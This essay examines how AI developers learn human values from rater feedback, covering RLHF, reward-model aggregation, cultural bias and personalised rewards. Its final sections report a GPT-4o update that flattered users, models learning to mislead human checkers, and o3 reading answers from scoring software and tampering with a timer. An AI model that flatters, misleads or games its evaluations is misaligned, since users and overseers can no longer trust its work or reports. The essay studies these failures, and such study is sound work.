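Raters compare answers, and the developers assume that these choices reflect the raters' values. That is true only if a rater reads both answers properly, understands them, and picks the one she would still want on reflection. At least one of the answers must also be something she wants.

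Next, the developers fit the reward model, which gives each answer the same score for everybody and treats every departure from those scores as Boltzmann noise. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model assumes that they all wanted the same thing and sometimes made mistakes. That would produce 73% agreement if they picked the better answer 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. But the contractors would agree just as often if they made no mistakes and split 84 to 16 on every pair because they wanted different things.

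In the last step, the developers adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over the model's answers. KL measures how far the adjusted model π has moved from the starting model π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Suppose the starting model gives a tactful answer 80% of the time and a blunt one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the blunt one higher by 1. With λ = 1, the adjusted model should be blunt about 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 almost always. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. What the model learned from text therefore still influences its answers after RLHF. A smaller λ weakens this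 influence, but it also moves the model further from the answers that people compared, and the developers have to assume that the scores are still right there.

### Written principles and feedback from machines

Laboratories have since automated much of the raters' work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), people compared answers for helpfulness, while a language model used a list of written principles to compare them for harmlessness. OpenAI reported in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) that it had trained models to reason about the text of its safety rules, with another model scoring their answers against those rules. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes using fixed rules to score answers in mathematics and programming, and reward models to stand in for human preferences for other tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains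 the reasons for its principles. The company said that its model Claude uses this document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers.

Such principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and because they are written down, outsiders can read and dispute them. A model can use them without innate human motives, but it must have learned what the words mean, which language models do from text. A rule against needless cruelty, for example, is useless to a model that has no idea what people find cruel.

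Written principles don't remove disagreement, because somebody has to choose them. In August 2025, OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and comparing their views with its rules. Participants mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the ones they disputed. But two people can agree with the same rule about respecting the user's beliefs and still want different answers to a question about grief.

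### One score for people who differ

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of what they call hidden context. This is anything that affects a rater's choice but is unavailable to the reward model, such as the rater's income, the day of the week or the instructions she was following.

They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. The company asks its users for feedback, and most of them come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for their studies, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point each from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grants then gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user on average, but 80%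 of the comparisons favour leaving them out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This ranking can differ from the majority's.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Nobody makes mistakes. The table shows how often each answer wins and the scores a reward model would fit to these comparisons, with A's score set to 0.

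| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters rank A first and so A beats each of the others head to head. It also predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. More data wouldn't correct these errors, because the table already describes unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey of links between voting theory and machine learning, lists this kind of misranking among the known failures of the Borda count.

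If the developers had never shown anyone C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40, so including an answer that nobody ranks first changes which of the other two wins. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and their favourite, A, would win.

Even when most raters prefer answer A to answer B, B may be the better answer to give. If the majority likes A only slightly more than B while the minority strongly dislikes A, B is a sensible compromise. If the majority cares a great deal and the minority hardly at all, A is better. Raters make the same comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on people making mistakes that the observer can't identify,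 but here the observer can fail even when no rater makes a mistake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a partial remedy on a public data set from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the judgements has no information about which standard a rater was using. On jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers), this model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates conflicting judgements. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range reduced the error rate on jailbreaks from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness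 fell only from 68% to 66%.

Avoiding answers with a wide range of scores suits jailbreaks, where caution is usually right. It would work poorly for an answer about Pell Grants, which a few people need and most find irrelevant, because that answer also has a wide range of scores.

### Whose preferences the models reflect

Early studies compared language models' answers with people's answers to opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues put about 1,500 questions from American polls to nine models. Models trained without human feedback answered most like moderates and people on lower incomes, while those trained with it answered more like liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 2,556 questions from international surveys and found that an Anthropic model's default answers were most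 like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer like people in a given country, the model changed its answers, but sometimes towards a stereotype.

The PRISM data set (2024) gives evidence of what people want from a chatbot, which polls don't show. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The models' ranking depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. But almost all the conversations were in English, and the typical participant held only six.

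In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Language models wrote all four answers, and the researchers selected two to represent opposite values. The contrasts were between religious or traditional values and secular ones, and between security and individual self-expression. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts.

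On average, people in each country were near the middle on both contrasts, with a wide spread. The models' English answers were almost all secular and in favour of self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's scores. The gap between the models and the average person is hard to dispute, but the spread among people is less certain because each person's score rests on only about seven choices per contrast. If people chose at random, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, so some of the apparent variety is noise.

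The similarity of the models' answers also limits what developers can learn from raters. Zhang and colleagues compare this limit to offering someone an apple or a banana when she wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. A devout rater would usually have to choose among four secular answers, so developers would learn nothing about her faith from her choice.

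The researchers considerably reduced this problem by asking a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. Of the resulting sets, 60% included a traditional answer. They then fine-tuned models to follow one side of a contrast. Models trained on independently written answers beat the originals only about half the time, while those trained on the varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o was both rater and judge, so the test shows what models can learn from the data, but not that real people would be satisfied.

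The researchers used varied answers to build the Community Alignment data set, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Having many raters per prompt helps show how much people disagree about a particular answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), whose data set also has many raters per question, reports that people often disagree.

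Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models contain knowledge of other values, but that their answers don't reflect it by default. Their instruction supports this, because it got the model to write traditional answers without new training. At least for broad contrasts like this, more knowledge of human nature would not have helped.

### Shared features and personal weights

If one score can't suit everybody, a developer could fit a separate reward model to each person, but nobody will rate thousands of answers for that purpose. Several groups proposed the same compromise in 2025. Person i's reward for answer y to prompt x is

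r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y)

φ is a list of features that every user shares, and w_i is a list of weights that says how much person i likes or dislikes each one. Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth. One answer scores 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, and another scores 1 and 3. A woman with weights of 1 and 0.2 values them at 2.2 and 1.6, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she picks the detailed answer about 65% of the time. A man with weights of 0.2 and 1 values them at 1.4 and 3.2, and picks the warm one about 86% of the time.

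In earlier work on robots and driving, designers usually wrote the features by hand (*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, 2021). The newer methods learn the features from many people's comparisons, then hold them fixed and learn only how much weight each new person gives to each one.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The method wasn't told what the properties were. With 32 learned features, it predicted about 70% of new people's choices after 10 comparisons each, and adapted well to them after 30. That is fast, because if someone is equally likely to like or dislike each property, their tastes contain 13 bits of information. A comparison reveals at most one bit, so no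 method could reliably identify those tastes in fewer than 13 comparisons.

When shown 10 of a simulated person's choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the rest no better than chance. The models were trained on an enormous amount of text about human tastes, but the simulated people had arbitrary tastes, such as liking adverbs and hating long answers. Such tastes are hard to infer from general knowledge of people.

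Fewer tests have used real people, and their results conflict. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose each question based on the person's earlier answers and need 10 to 20 questions to estimate the weights. People preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. The comparison doesn't show how much of this preference came from personalization, because some of the changes might have pleased everyone.

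Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reported that their method predicted 71% of new people's choices on PRISM from about four examples per person, compared with 61% for a single reward model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, later found that the released code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the formatting, the method's accuracy fell from about 98% in their runs to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it started from. They say the original researchers attributed the discrepancy to this formatting error.

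Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. Adding the personal part changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the result was no better for the 37 people who had made at least 250 comparisons each. For new people with five examples, personal weights made predictions about one point worse, because they fitted noise. (A method called *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* (2026) responds to that problem by estimating a range of plausible weights for each person instead of a single set.)

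These results don't show that people's tastes are all alike. The method detected artificial personal tastes that the researchers planted in the PRISM data, but real tastes may be weaker, or may vary by subject, as when someone wants brief answers about cooking and long ones about her health. The method also relied on features from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, features learned without distinguishing between raters were useless for personalising, so the features Eldagla and colleagues used may have lacked information about personal taste.

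We therefore don't know how many dimensions are needed to describe real people's preferences. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, say that 21 categories, such as clarity, accuracy and humour, capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences. They had GPT-4o guess the reasons for 18,319 choices and sorted its guesses into categories, so the figure is the share of guessed reasons that fit the 21 categories, not a measure of how much people differ. Nearly everyone likes clarity, for example, but if everyone gives it the same weight, it can't explain why they disagree.

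### People unlike the raters

Shared features are common structure that a general-purpose learner finds in data. They suit a new person only if they include what she cares about. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the choice of features limits which reward functions a machine can learn.

In many Aboriginal communities in Australia, people avoid naming someone who has recently died. If no rater cared about this, nothing in the training would have led the reward model to form a feature for it. A woman from such a community could then rate a thousand answers without the model learning what was wrong, because no combination of weights on its existing features, such as detail and warmth, would express it. The underlying language model can probably detect whether an answer names a dead person, so developers could add the feature if they noticed it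 was missing.

The studies hardly test this. Barreto and colleagues drew their simulated newcomers from the same distribution as the raters. They prove that, with a fixed number of raters, some error can remain however many comparisons each rater makes. In theory, then, a developer who can collect 10,000 comparisons learns most by asking 10,000 people for one each. But the proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the future users, and people from five countries, however many, aren't a random sample of the world. Eldagla and colleagues did test what they had learned from PRISM on Community Alignment, where it predicted choices less well than the general reward model did. But the data sets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, so the change of raters may not be the cause.

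If people share a set of evolved motives, features learned from a varied enough group should cover most of what anyone wants, and people should differ only in how much weight they give each feature. Schwartz's surveys suggest something like this for broad values, but it is much less likely to hold for particular rules. Many people want to respect the dead, for example, but a system has to learn how to do so from the people concerned.

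Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study which things a learner treats as similar, an assumption that comes before any weights. Suppose a machine has learned that people condemn reading someone's diary. If it treats diaries and letters as similar, it will avoid reading that person's letters too. If it groups acts by whether they involve paper, it may predict that people also object to reading newspapers. Wynn and Sucholutsky collected people's judgements of actions on ten aspects of values, including fairness and honesty, and trained machines to learn them by choosing actions and receiving the judgements as rewards. Machines generalised better and did less harm while learning when their sense of similarity was closer to people's.

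This supports part of what Tooby and Cosmides say about children, that a learner does better if it already divides up the world as its teachers do. It doesn't show that this way of dividing it up has to be innate. The researchers also collected similarity judgements from language models, and any resemblance between the models' judgements and people's must have come from training.

### What innate structure could repair

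A machine trained on feedback can fail because it hasn't learned what someone values, because it has learned what raters approve of instead, or because it has learned the person's values but doesn't act on them. Innate structure would help differently in each case.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can pick the answer that suits a particular person, on subjects such as entertainment, personal development and society. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject, although near-perfect scores were possible. A prior about human nature would help a machine learn what people have in common, but these errors mostly reflect a lack of knowledge about what is particular to one person. A human stranger, even with the same innate nature as that person, would also have to get to know her.

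*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case in which a model learned to win users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in early trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

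Raters can also approve wrong answers because they miss the errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems.

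The raters in these cases had a complete human nature, which was part of the problem because people everywhere enjoy praise. Giving a machine the same drives wouldn't stop it from learning to flatter, and Byrnes's approval drive could strengthen that tendency. The machine needs an account of when people's approval is a poor guide to what they want. People have one, and some of it may be innate, but developers can also write it down or have the machine learn it from text. OpenAI's managers recognised the flattery as a mistake by giving more weight to what people said on reflection than to their ratings at the time. That weighting is a normative assumption that couldn't have come from the ratings alone.

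In *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that a model failed to act on its knowledge of what users want. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer stored in the scoring software, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that the program appeared fast. When asked about such behaviour afterwards, o3 acknowledged that it wasn't what the user wanted.

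More knowledge of human values, innate or learned, would not have prevented this, because the model could already state the relevant value correctly. Innate structure could help here only if it consisted of motives, such as the sympathy that Byrnes hopes engineers can copy from the brain. Nobody has yet shown that copied motives would survive training that rewards cheating, and people with such motives still cheat in exams. Developers could also stop rewarding the cheating, which they can do without a theory of human nature if their scoring software detects it.
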